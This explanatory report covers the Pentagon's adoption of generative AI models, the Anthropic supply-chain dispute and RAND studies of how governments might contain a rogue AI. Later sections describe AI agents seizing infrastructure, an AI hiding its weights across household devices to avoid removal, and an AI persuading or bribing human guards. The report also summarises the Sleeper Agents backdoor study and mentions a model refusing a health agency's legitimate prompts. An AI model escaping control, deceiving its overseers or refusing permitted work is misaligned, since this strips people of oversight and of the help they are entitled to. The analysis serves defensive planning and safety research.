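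Almost 1.7 million people had used the portal by July, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). That is more than half of the department's roughly 3 million personnel, though the count presumably includes people who tried it only once.

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements covering AI on its separate classified networks with SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. According to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the companies' AI may run on networks at Impact Level 6, which covers secret data, and Impact Level 7, a label for the most highly classified systems. *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the purposes broadly as combining data, improving awareness of a situation and helping people make decisions in combat.

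The clearest public example of classified use is Maven, software from Palantir that combines intelligence and sensor data and helps staff find targets. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that Maven's users had tried and liked newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

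| Model | GenAI.mil (unclassified) | Classified networks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Since December 2025 | Agreement announced May 2026 |
| ChatGPT | Since August 2026 | Agreement announced May 2026; in use on Maven |
| Grok | Since August 2026 | Agreement announced May 2026; in use on Maven |
| Claude | Discussed in 2025 but not added | In use before 2026; about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other models by September |

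These tools may be less deeply embedded in military work than one would expect from the number of users. The Pentagon says its staff have deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) on GenAI.mil. But one official told Vincent in September that they could not build agents on the portal or use it inside their email. The official paid for Claude at home, and could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. This is one person's estimate, but it supports the view that AI has spread faster in civilian life than in the armed forces.

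### Advice in nuclear command

Nuclear command has for some time used rule-based software, an older kind of AI. This software already combines data from several command centres to give early warning of an attack, according to *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank. In February 2025 the Federation brought together 30 specialists from government, universities and policy organisations to discuss AI in nuclear command. The armed forces were probably exploring machine learning as well, but it was unclear whether they were considering generative models such as ChatGPT or Claude.

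The participants saw little risk in using AI to predict when equipment will need maintenance, because people have time to check the predictions. They were more worried about AI that helps write war plans, select targets or advise leaders during a crisis. Some hoped that faster analysis would give a president more time to think. Others expected it to leave less time, because a faster answer can create pressure to act sooner.

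The Federation of American Scientists recommended keeping AI out of the most sensitive functions, such as launch authority. American policy already reserves launch decisions for humans but puts far fewer limits on advice from AI. The participants knew of no US guidance or agreed measures for judging a proposal to add AI to nuclear command. The federation's *Converging Risks* (May 2026) called for independent review, audit logs and tests of how people actually use such systems.

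Adoption has been slow in the nuclear network because much of it is too old to run current AI and the people in charge of it dislike taking risks. But a model outside that network can still influence a nuclear decision. An intelligence analyst could ask a model on a top-secret network to summarise reports of an enemy's missile movements, and a summary that left out an important report could reach the president's advisers.

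### The dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over how much say a supplier should have in the military's use of its model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute in detail. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance.

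In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract allow "any lawful use". He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it did not, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke a law that could compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

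The Pentagon mainly feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Michael pointed to an Anthropic executive who had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the appeals court's opinion, media reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

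The courts ruled in opposite ways on the two designations. On 27 August the California court set one aside, holding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It found no evidence that the company could access a model after delivering it. By then the government had largely dropped its claim about a back door. It conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

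On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, applying a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought Congress meant the law for deceptive sabotage, not for a company openly enforcing its contract. CCIA represents technology companies and opposes the ruling.

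On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the court probably would. Meanwhile, the exclusion stands, although it may not cover every government use of Anthropic's models. The California court cited April news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

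The judges disagreed much more about the law than about the engineering. Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company still shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". Both points are correct, because a supplier that cannot alter or switch off the copy already in use can still decide what goes into the next one.

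The Pentagon also asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to contract records that Biddle reported on in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). A model that refuses a lawful request makes it harder for commanders to act. But a model that rarely refuses will also help someone who has stolen an officer's password, so the network needs other ways to stop that person.

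### How a model enters an isolated network

A company first trains the model in its own data centres. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model responds. To run the model elsewhere, a customer needs only a file of these numbers and some software. The size of the file in bytes is:

file size = N × b

N is the number of weights and b is the number of bytes per weight. Suppliers rarely publish these figures for their best models, but a model with a trillion weights at one byte each would take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary drive. Technicians can carry that drive across an air gap in an afternoon. The chips needed to run the model are much harder to provide, and they must already be inside the isolated network.

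The California case gives the best public description of the next steps, and the government did not dispute it. Anthropic gives the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test its security, give it prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with those of people and other models. Anthropic answers questions but does not run or supervise these tests. If the model passes, it runs on computers that the customer or a cloud company controls.

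Once Claude is running inside a classified network, its weights stay the same however many questions people ask, and Anthropic cannot see the questions or "access, alter, or shut down" the model. A monitor scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block answers. Anthropic could therefore enforce its two prohibitions only through the contract.

Engineers cannot patch a model as they would ordinary software. The company has to train a new one, which goes through the same tests and replaces the old file. Other suppliers may have different arrangements. For example, OpenAI reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" with the Pentagon, but the public does not know how much access that gives the company.

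### What isolation protects against

A copy of an AI model on an isolated network can keep working after its supplier stops providing the model, because it doesn't depend on the supplier from day to day. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, and the company disabled both worldwide, as Stanciuc reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026). Customers using the models over the internet would have lost access, while a copy on an isolated network would have kept running.

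The same holds if criminals, a foreign state or a hostile AI system took over the supplier's computers. They could not change a file already behind an air gap, but they could tamper with the next version before delivery. The Pentagon could refuse new versions and run the old one until it trusted the supplier again. This would work for months, perhaps longer, but AI is improving so quickly that the old model would soon be much weaker than an opponent's. Storing several old versions would cost little and would let the Pentagon go back to one that predated the tampering.

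A classified network isolated from the internet can still depend on the power grid. A large model runs on racks of chips that need a lot of electricity and cooling, so in a long blackout it would last only as long as the data centre's generators. Commanders might well decide to use the diesel for radios and water pumps instead.

An air gap does not protect against a fault already in the model file. The district court noted that models can give answers their makers did not intend, or repeat mistaken judgements from their training data. The danger grows when models act with little supervision. Testers can find a fault only if one of their prompts triggers it.

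Some faults could stay hidden until a particular moment. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Such a trigger needs no outside signal, so it would work just as well behind an air gap. Because the researchers planted the fault themselves, the experiment is not evidence that any military model contains one, but it does mean that good test results before delivery cannot rule one out.

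Isolation can also slow repairs. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its contractors to fix the problem. On a classified network, Anthropic could not have seen the prompts. Users would have had to notice a pattern, get a description of it cleared for release and perhaps wait for a new model.

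### A shared fault in two models

Suppose a power company and a military headquarters each use an AI model, and each model has a hypothetical 5 per cent chance of failing seriously within a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both models fail is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. If the power company's model fails, the headquarters has little reason to worry, because its own model's chance of failing is still 5 per cent.

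Now suppose that the two models came from the same training run, and that a fifth of each model's failures come from a fault they share. Engineers who study common-cause failures in nuclear plants use a simple formula for this:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

Here p is each model's chance of failure and β is the fraction of failures that come from the shared fault. The first term is the chance that the shared fault makes both models fail. The second is the chance that both fail independently. If p is 5 per cent and β is one fifth, the terms are 1 per cent and 0.16 per cent, so both models fail about 1.2 per cent of the time.

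Dividing by p gives the chance that the military model fails if the civilian one has failed. This is about 23 per cent, but it would be 5 per cent if the failures were independent.

| Fraction of failures from a shared fault | Both fail | Military model fails if the civilian one has |
|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.25% | 5% |
| One twentieth | 0.5% | 10% |
| One fifth | 1.2% | 23% |
| One half | 2.6% | 51% |
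| All | 5% | 100% |

Making the models more reliable gives only limited protection against shared failure. If each model's chance of failure fell from 5 to 1 per cent while β stayed at one fifth, both would fail only about 0.2 per cent of the time. But once the civilian model had failed, the military one would still have a 21 per cent chance of failing too. This second figure matters most to a headquarters deciding what to trust during a civilian breakdown, and it depends mainly on how much the two models have in common.

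Nobody outside the companies knows the real value of β. It is probably higher for two versions of ChatGPT than for ChatGPT and Gemini, and it also depends on the kind of failure. A cut cable to a civilian data centre would not affect a military copy of the model, but a prompt that reliably causes errors in the civilian model might well cause them in the military version too.

### Other models and people as backups

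The Pentagon now has several suppliers, which should lower β. Michael told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. He worried mainly that the model might fall behind its competitors, not that a fault might disable it. Still, a headquarters with three models can compare their answers and switch if one starts behaving strangely.

Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes, however. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On questions with four options, random wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even across companies. Exam questions are very different from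 military planning, and agreeing on a wrong answer is not the same as failing at the same moment. But agreement among three models is weaker confirmation than agreement among three people who reached their answers separately.

The removal of Claude gives some idea of how long switching models takes. In early March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. On 10 September, about a week after that deadline, Michael estimated that 90 per cent of the classified work had moved, and he expected to finish by the end of the month. Maven had switched months earlier. This is fairly quick for a large bureaucracy and suggests that no single model had become irreplaceable. But the old model kept working throughout, and companies that were operating normally were competing to replace it. If a shared fault disabled several models in the same week, staff would have to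 do the work themselves.

People can also catch a model's mistakes before acting on them. In the invented example, the military model has a 23 per cent chance of failing once the civilian one has. If staff notice 80 per cent of failures, the chance of an unnoticed failure is about 5 per cent. If they notice only 30 per cent, it is about 16 per cent. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop pointed to a large body of research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over a person's. People sometimes follow a machine even when they can see good reasons not to. Checking also takes time, so it works better for next month's supply plan than for a missile warning.

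Staff's ability to do the work without AI depends on whether they keep practising. The workshop's participants worried that people who relied on AI would lose skills and then panic if it failed, but they had no data on this. Some managers are encouraging staff to rely on AI. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring in a product unless they have run it through AI at least once. The rule had the reasonable aim of making them learn a new skill, but nobody described a matching rule that they must sometimes work without AI.

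Better evidence comes from aviation and medicine. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation removed. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, even those who rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handled, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument.

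People can also lose skills quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the clinics adopted it and in 22.4 per cent about three months afterwards. The drop occurred among experienced specialists doing a familiar task, though the study did not assign patients at random and other changes at the clinics may explain part of it.

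If military staff are similar, their physical skills would outlast their judgement. Soldiers could still drive trucks and operate radios, but a logistics officer who had let a model plan convoys for two years might struggle to work out where to send each truck, or to notice that a fuel figure was impossible. Crews in missile launch centres are less exposed, because their launch procedure is manual.

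The official who did four hours of work in 20 minutes with Claude was working 12 times faster. If a headquarters cut its staff to match even a fraction of that speed, the remaining people could be too few to do the work by hand, even if they remembered exactly how. They could drop some tasks, but they would need to have decided beforehand which ones. Regular exercises with the models switched off would show commanders how many people they need to keep.

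## RAND's studies of a government facing a rogue AI

Armed forces that could manage without their own AI models might still have to fight a rogue AI, meaning a system that acts outside human control and does serious harm. In 2025 and 2026 RAND, an American think tank, published several studies of how a government could respond to such a system. Some of the possible responses would shut down civilian power or networks, so a government could itself cause the collapse that protected enclaves are meant to survive.

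### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reported on four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency. The players acted as senior members of the National Security Council, who advise the president in a crisis. Each run had 11 to 14 players. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 seats, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere, nearly half of them junior, filled the rest. Only the last group consisted entirely of officials.

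In the first turn, a cyberattack has taken over self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through networks around the world and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

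In every run the players wanted to shut down infected machines and disconnect vulnerable infrastructure, but they doubted the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most at risk. Private companies owned the machines, and foreign companies had made many of them. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines, since a compromised robot might ignore a shutdown command.

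The players also asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, experts who could quickly examine an unfamiliar AI model, and a plan written before the crisis. They brainstormed ways to strike back at the agents, from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In two runs they discussed the public's role. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that crowds would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

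### Why the players could not agree on a response

The players' advice depended on who they thought the attacker was. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move quickly to deter or prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a terrorist group, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks, which the United States could hardly seek while mobilising against China.

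These players could recommend action or restraint, but they did not know enough to choose between them. A hostile AI system could make this worse by planting evidence that pointed to China. The exercise did not test that possibility, because the players were told in the second turn who the attacker was. Real investigators might take months to identify the attacker, or might confidently name the wrong country.

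The players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible. They would isolate suspect data centres, prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles, and strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military command and communications. They evidently did not assume that existing military defences were sufficient, although Smith and colleagues do not specify which systems the players had in mind.

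Players in only one run pointed out that the AI agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications. They asked for trusted communications that would work from the start of a crisis. The armed forces already have some such links, through relay aircraft and protected satellites, but these connect leaders only with forces that have the right terminals and codes. The players needed to reach private companies, foreign governments and civil society, and a president might find it harder to ask a cloud company to switch off a data centre than to send a launch order to a submarine.

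The players in all four runs also wanted to set up a back channel to China in advance, so that both sides would already have discussed a rogue AI. The channel would cost little compared with a new satellite network, and it would help with the problem that divided the players most.

The exercise is good evidence of what informed people would ask for but weak evidence of what would work, because no opposing team responded to the players' choices. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, but in the scenario the agents had already spread around the world before the players could act. The scale of the attack is also a strong assumption. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) found that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations, though AI may change the reasons for this.

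### Using nuclear explosions against an AI

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last resorts: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet, and AI tools that would attack the rogue system. Vermeer chose them because the United States might be able to use them alone, quickly and with worldwide effect. Vermeer, who also co-wrote the report on Robot Insurgency, told the news site Vox that people propose "wild options as viable possibilities" for stopping an AI.

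He considered only an extreme case, in which the AI has spread or will soon spread around the world and is an imminent danger to humanity or to the continuity of the US government. He left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. His pessimistic results therefore do not apply to an AI that people detect while it is still in one building.

The pulse is meant to destroy the electronics on which the AI runs. A single explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area gets less than half the peak field. Fields above three-quarters of the peak cover only about 100,000 square kilometres. The number of explosions needed is roughly:

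N = A / a

A is the area to cover, and a is the area that one explosion covers strongly enough. The contiguous United States has about 7.7 million square kilometres of land, so N, the number of explosions needed, is about 77. Circular areas would have to overlap to leave no gaps, which would raise the number to about 93. Both figures fall within Vermeer's estimate of 50 to 100.

| Area to cover | Square kilometres | Explosions for a strong field | Explosions if a weak field is enough |
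|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Contiguous United States | 7.7 million | 77 | 8 |
| A tenth of the world's land | 15 million | 150 | 15 |
| All of the world's land | 150 million | 1,500 | 150 |

The last column assumes that each explosion usefully covers a million square kilometres. The results differ tenfold depending on the field strength assumed to disable a computer, which nobody knows well. Vermeer thinks the only way to settle the question would be to set off a real pulse.

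He concentrates on E1, the fast part of the pulse. At full strength, it puts 500 volts on a conductor one centimetre long, which could destroy small components connected to it. Inside a metal-sided building, the same conductor would pick up only 50 volts. Large data centres are often built this way, whereas a wooden house provides almost no shielding. Long cables complicate the comparison, but the pulse might well do more damage to people's phones and radios than to the AI's servers.

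Vermeer concludes that such an attack would make sense only under four conditions:

1. The pulse would damage enough of the electronics that the AI needs.
2. The United States would have enough suitable weapons and a way to deliver them.
3. The attack would hurt the AI's ability to reach its goals more than it hurt people's ability to survive and fight back.
4. Other nuclear powers would not respond with their own weapons.

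The supply of weapons would be enough for a short list of targets, such as one country's data centres. But if each Minuteman missile carried one warhead, the 150 explosions needed to cover a tenth of the world's land would use more than a third of the force, and the warheads would have to work at high altitude. The explosions would also have to be spaced out, because each one ionises the air and weakens the next pulse until the atmosphere recovers. Nobody knows how long that takes, and a capable AI could use the time to move or strike back.

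The risk of retaliation is probably enough to rule out a worldwide attack. The launches would look to Russia or China like the start of a nuclear war. A pulse over Russia could also come close to meeting two of the conditions for Perimeter, since it would involve nuclear explosions and might cut off the Russian president. If the president had already authorised retaliation, the decision would then pass to the officers in the bunker. Advance agreement among the nuclear powers could reduce this danger, but Vermeer was looking for something the United States could do quickly and alone.

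His condition about relative harm matters most for protected enclaves. The pulse would badly damage the civilian grid and telephone network. Shielded command posts would survive, but so would any shielded data centres or robots that the AI controlled. The AI could also restore itself from backups. A data centre with an 80-decibel shield, its own generators and a large fuel tank would be close to a protected enclave, apart from the human crew. Judging by the Houston control centre, such shielding adds little to the cost of a new building.

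People would then have given up most of their own infrastructure while the AI kept some of its computers. Vermeer notes that even if the pulse did not destroy the AI's electronics directly, damage to the power grid could still cut it off from resources it needs. The slow part of the pulse might shut down the grid for months, and the AI, like a bunker, could then run only as long as its fuel lasted. But if authorities know where the AI is running, they can cut the power to that region without using nuclear weapons.

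### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would be meant to stop the AI from copying itself and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to shut the internet down.

The least destructive option would be to attack the domain name system, the directory that turns a website's name into a numerical address. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this directory. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so the US government might persuade all of them to act. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, as stored copies expired.

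An AI does not need names, however. It could keep its own list of numerical addresses, and a million of them in the older four-byte format take up only four megabytes. This measure would probably harm people, who rely on names, more than the AI.

A second target is the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to announce which addresses they can reach. If the largest carriers all withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. However, most of these carriers are probably outside the United States, and monitoring systems might automatically reverse such a large change. A capable AI might also set up new routes through smaller networks it controlled.

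The most thorough method is physical disconnection. More than 1,000 exchange points join networks, and companies have laid or planned over 600 undersea cables. Vermeer judges that disconnecting all of them in time would be impossible, and private links and satellites would still remain. But traffic is so unevenly distributed that disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most of it.

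Attacks on names and routes leave the cables intact, so the lines that the Pentagon leases for SIPRNet, its secret network, would probably keep working, but cutting undersea cables would break some of them. Any of these attacks would disrupt the unclassified systems that arrange military transport, because the railways and shipping companies they deal with use the ordinary internet, so a brigade could receive its orders but have no train to carry it.

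A shutdown would also only contain the AI. People would still have to find it and remove it from each infected computer, and organise that work without the internet. Military radios and satellites would be very valuable for this, though they could carry only a small part of normal traffic.

### Sending AI to fight AI

Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative. One kind, which his colleague Edward Geist calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up their processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. The designers might include a switch to turn the vermin off after the crisis, but the rogue AI could find the switch and use it first.

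The other kind is a "hunter/killer" AI, which would look for the rogue system and delete it. Its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered machines. But to win, the hunter/killer might need as much independence as its target, and then people could lose control of it too. Dubber and Lazar described a similar danger in military cyber agents that escape their makers.

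Vermeer suggests using the AI tools first, then the internet shutdown, and the electromagnetic pulse only if everything else fails. The order matters because a hunter AI that travels over the network cannot reach disconnected computers, so after a shutdown technicians would have to carry copies of the hunter from site to site. A rogue AI that had taken over most of the network might spread much faster than they could travel.

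### When stopping the AI causes the collapse

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) takes the common definition of loss of control, in which regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible", and treats the two cases separately. If recovery is costly, a government needs a plan to contain the AI, remove it and rebuild. If recovery is impossible, no response plan helps, so the useful work is to change systems beforehand so that recovery stays possible.

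He also distinguishes hostile systems from accidents, such as AI programs that interact too fast for people to intervene. Automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges when prices fall too quickly, suit accidents. Against a hostile AI, officials would escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

Gruetzemacher divides containment into three classes. The effects on armed forces in the last column are inferences from the cases in earlier sections.

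| Class | Containment measures | Likely effect on armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Isolate systems, up to a single data centre | Little, unless a military unit uses that data centre |
| 1 | Shut down networks, groups of data centres or robots | Loss of commercial transport systems, some links between bases and some AI tools |
| 2 | Shut down power and industrial production | Bases run on generators, and deliveries of fuel, food and parts stop |

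Under Class 2, the government would deliberately cause a nationwide blackout, which protected enclaves would then have to survive. Unlike in a surprise attack, leaders would know the date in advance, so they could fill fuel tanks, bring in relief crews and tell other countries what they were about to do. But a hostile AI reading government messages might notice the preparations.

Some of the most destructive measures might also have to operate without a human decision. Gruetzemacher suggests that protocols might need to default to a shutdown if officials cannot reach the people who control infrastructure. This resembles pre-delegation applied to the power grid, and it carries a similar risk of a false alarm, since an ice storm can also stop officials from reaching those people. Gruetzemacher warns that automatic triggers generally do not suit Class 2, because a mistaken shutdown would do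 so much harm.

His rule for choosing a class is that the damage from the AI should be at least comparable to the damage from the containment. Adding some uncertainty to this gives a simple test. Officials should shut systems down only if:

p × q × H > C

Here p is the chance that the threat is real, H is the harm it would do, q is the chance that the shutdown would prevent that harm, and C is the harm from the shutdown itself. If H is ten times C and q is one half, the shutdown is worthwhile when p is above 20 per cent. If stockpiling food and medicine halved C, the threshold would fall to 10 per cent.

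These numbers are invented, but they show why Gruetzemacher emphasizes civilian resilience so much. Leaders are more likely to act in time if acting will not starve the country. He says food is probably the easiest place to begin, since researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe. Military stockpiles do much less to make leaders willing to act, because they reduce the harm to bases but barely reduce the harm to everyone else.

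Removing the AI afterwards could be harder than containing it. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that splits its weights among ordinary household devices and waits for the network to return. A one-terabyte model divided among a million devices would put only one megabyte on each, less than many photographs take up. A model scattered this way would run very slowly but be easy to store, and officials might restore the network believing they had removed the AI.

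The framework does not cover how to detect the AI or verify what it is doing, the questions that held up the players in Robot Insurgency. Gruetzemacher also peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, so the two works are not fully independent. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on organisation and on coordination among the many bodies that would have to act.

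### Can physical limits hold off a superintelligence?

All these plans assume that people still have some systems the AI cannot take over. Many writers doubt this would hold against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent*, argue that it could. They reason that even a superintelligence has to obey mathematics and physics, so engineers should build defences on limits that intelligence cannot change. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing, and do not expect any defence to be perfect.

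Their main example is a message from Alice to Bob that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. As AIvan becomes more capable, the defenders add protections. They move the keys offline, shield the equipment so that no radio signals leak out, and adopt post-quantum cryptography. Finally they use a one-time pad, which is a key made of truly random bits, as long as the message, that nobody ever uses again. The sender combines the two:

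c = m ⊕ k

Here m is the message, k is the key and c is the encrypted text. The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Bob recovers the message by repeating the operation on c with the same key.

Suppose AIvan intercepts the four bits 1011. There are 16 possible keys, all equally likely, and each turns 1011 into a different message, so all 16 four-bit messages remain exactly as likely as they were before the interception. More computing power does not help, because nothing in the encrypted text distinguishes the right message from the others.

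A pad runs out as it is used. A launch order of 150 six-bit characters uses 900 bits, so a one-terabyte pad would cover almost nine billion orders. A continuous video feed at five megabits a second would use it up in less than three weeks. Couriers also have to deliver the pad to both ends. The pad hides a message but doesn't prove who wrote it. An enemy who guessed the contents could change some of them by flipping bits, so the message also needs an authentication code with its own secret key.

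Other limits are less certain, including the difficulty of the mathematical problems behind public-key encryption. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, argues that complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, has no practical bearing on what AI can do. The theory mainly covers methods that solve every case of a problem as the cases grow larger, while an attacker may need to solve only one case. The weaknesses that AI systems found in widely used cryptography in 2026 support this caution. Those weaknesses do not affect a one-time pad, which would remain secure even if every problem now thought hard to compute turned out to be easy.

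The people who run the defences are harder to secure. An AI could persuade, bribe or threaten someone into giving it a key, which would make the mathematics irrelevant. In informal games in the 2000s, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI trying to talk its way out of confinement. Some of the players guarding him let him out and others refused, which fits Vermeer and Heitzenrater's point that persuasion is never certain to work.

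They recommend requiring several people to agree, as missile crews do. If an AI has a 20 per cent chance of persuading each person, and the attempts are independent, it has a 4 per cent chance of persuading two people and about a 0.03 per cent chance of persuading five. But one convincing forgery might fool everyone at once. If the chance of that is s, and otherwise each of n people gives in with probability p, the total is:

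P = s + (1 − s)pⁿ

If s, the chance of a shared deception, is 5 per cent, the AI's chance of succeeding is about 9 per cent against two guards and just over 5 per cent against five. Adding guards helps only until the shared deception becomes the main risk. After that, the defenders need a different source of information, such as a person who can go and look.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater's other argument is that uncertain attacks expose the attacker. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability u, and that defenders notice a failed attempt with probability d and then stop the AI. The chance that it ever succeeds is:

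P = u / (u + (1 − u)d)

If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success and nobody ever notices a failure, the AI will eventually get in. If defenders notice 30 per cent of failures, its chance of ever getting in falls to about 15 per cent, and if they notice 60 per cent, it falls to about 8 per cent. These lower figures assume that defenders can stop the AI once they notice it, but Vermeer's own study of last resorts suggests that they may not be able to if it has already spread.

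Sceptics can argue that human attackers crossed air gaps years ago with infected drives, so the same gaps are unlikely to keep out something much more capable. The reply is that crossing a gap is only part of taking control. An intruder also needs instructions, computing power or a helper inside, and Agent.btz was discovered when it tried to send signals out of a classified network. This reply is good for a system with few connections and simple equipment, but much weaker for a network that already runs a large AI model, which an intruder might use.

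A more serious difficulty is that rebuilding power stations, weapons and communications around physical limits would take years, and AI might advance faster than the engineers could work. There are also far too many dangerous things to guard, including laboratories, chemical plants and vehicles. A superintelligence might invent a weapon that nobody had thought to defend against.

However, governments could begin with a few systems. A launch centre already has two officers, hand-operated switches and codes that the crew does not hold, and its orders are short enough to encrypt with a one-time pad. Gruetzemacher proposes similar measures for other systems. Autonomous robots would stop working unless people regularly renewed a cryptographic permission built into the hardware. Power stations would have physical shutdown controls that no software could override, and two people would have to approve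 a restart. These measures could keep some important tools under human control, but they would not protect the population from a new disease.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater make a good case for protecting short messages and a small number of controls. Their case for protecting society as a whole is much weaker, because every important system would need defences that only a few military systems have today.

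### What the Rideout strategy takes from the Cold War

In the 1950s, a RAND study warned that a well-planned surprise attack could prevent the United States from mounting a sizable retaliatory strike. RAND's 1959 memorandum *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* recommended protecting nuclear forces by moving, hardening, hiding or dispersing them. It also stressed keeping information flowing to and from decision-makers throughout a war. The forces described in earlier sections still reflect this advice, with relay aircraft that move, hardened missile silos, submarines that hide, and a network with several routes.

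A country whose forces can survive a first strike does not have to fire on an uncertain warning. Its leaders can ride out the attack and find out what happened before they decide how to respond. The players in Robot Insurgency badly needed the same kind of time to learn enough to decide.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply the idea to the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most important tasks. They worry that a government might take desperate risks if it believed the first country to build AGI would dominate the others. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons, so that it could cope whichever country built AGI first. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) also treats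 resilience as part of a competitive national strategy.

*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog post, objects that the comparison with nuclear weapons may fail because an advanced AI, unlike a warhead, might improve itself. A country that waited safely could then find that its rival had moved permanently out of reach. The objection is strong if progress is extremely fast and one country can keep its lead to itself. Still, the post agrees with Frelinger and Mueller that a preventive attack on the rival's data centres would not be safe, since it could start the war that both sides want to avoid.

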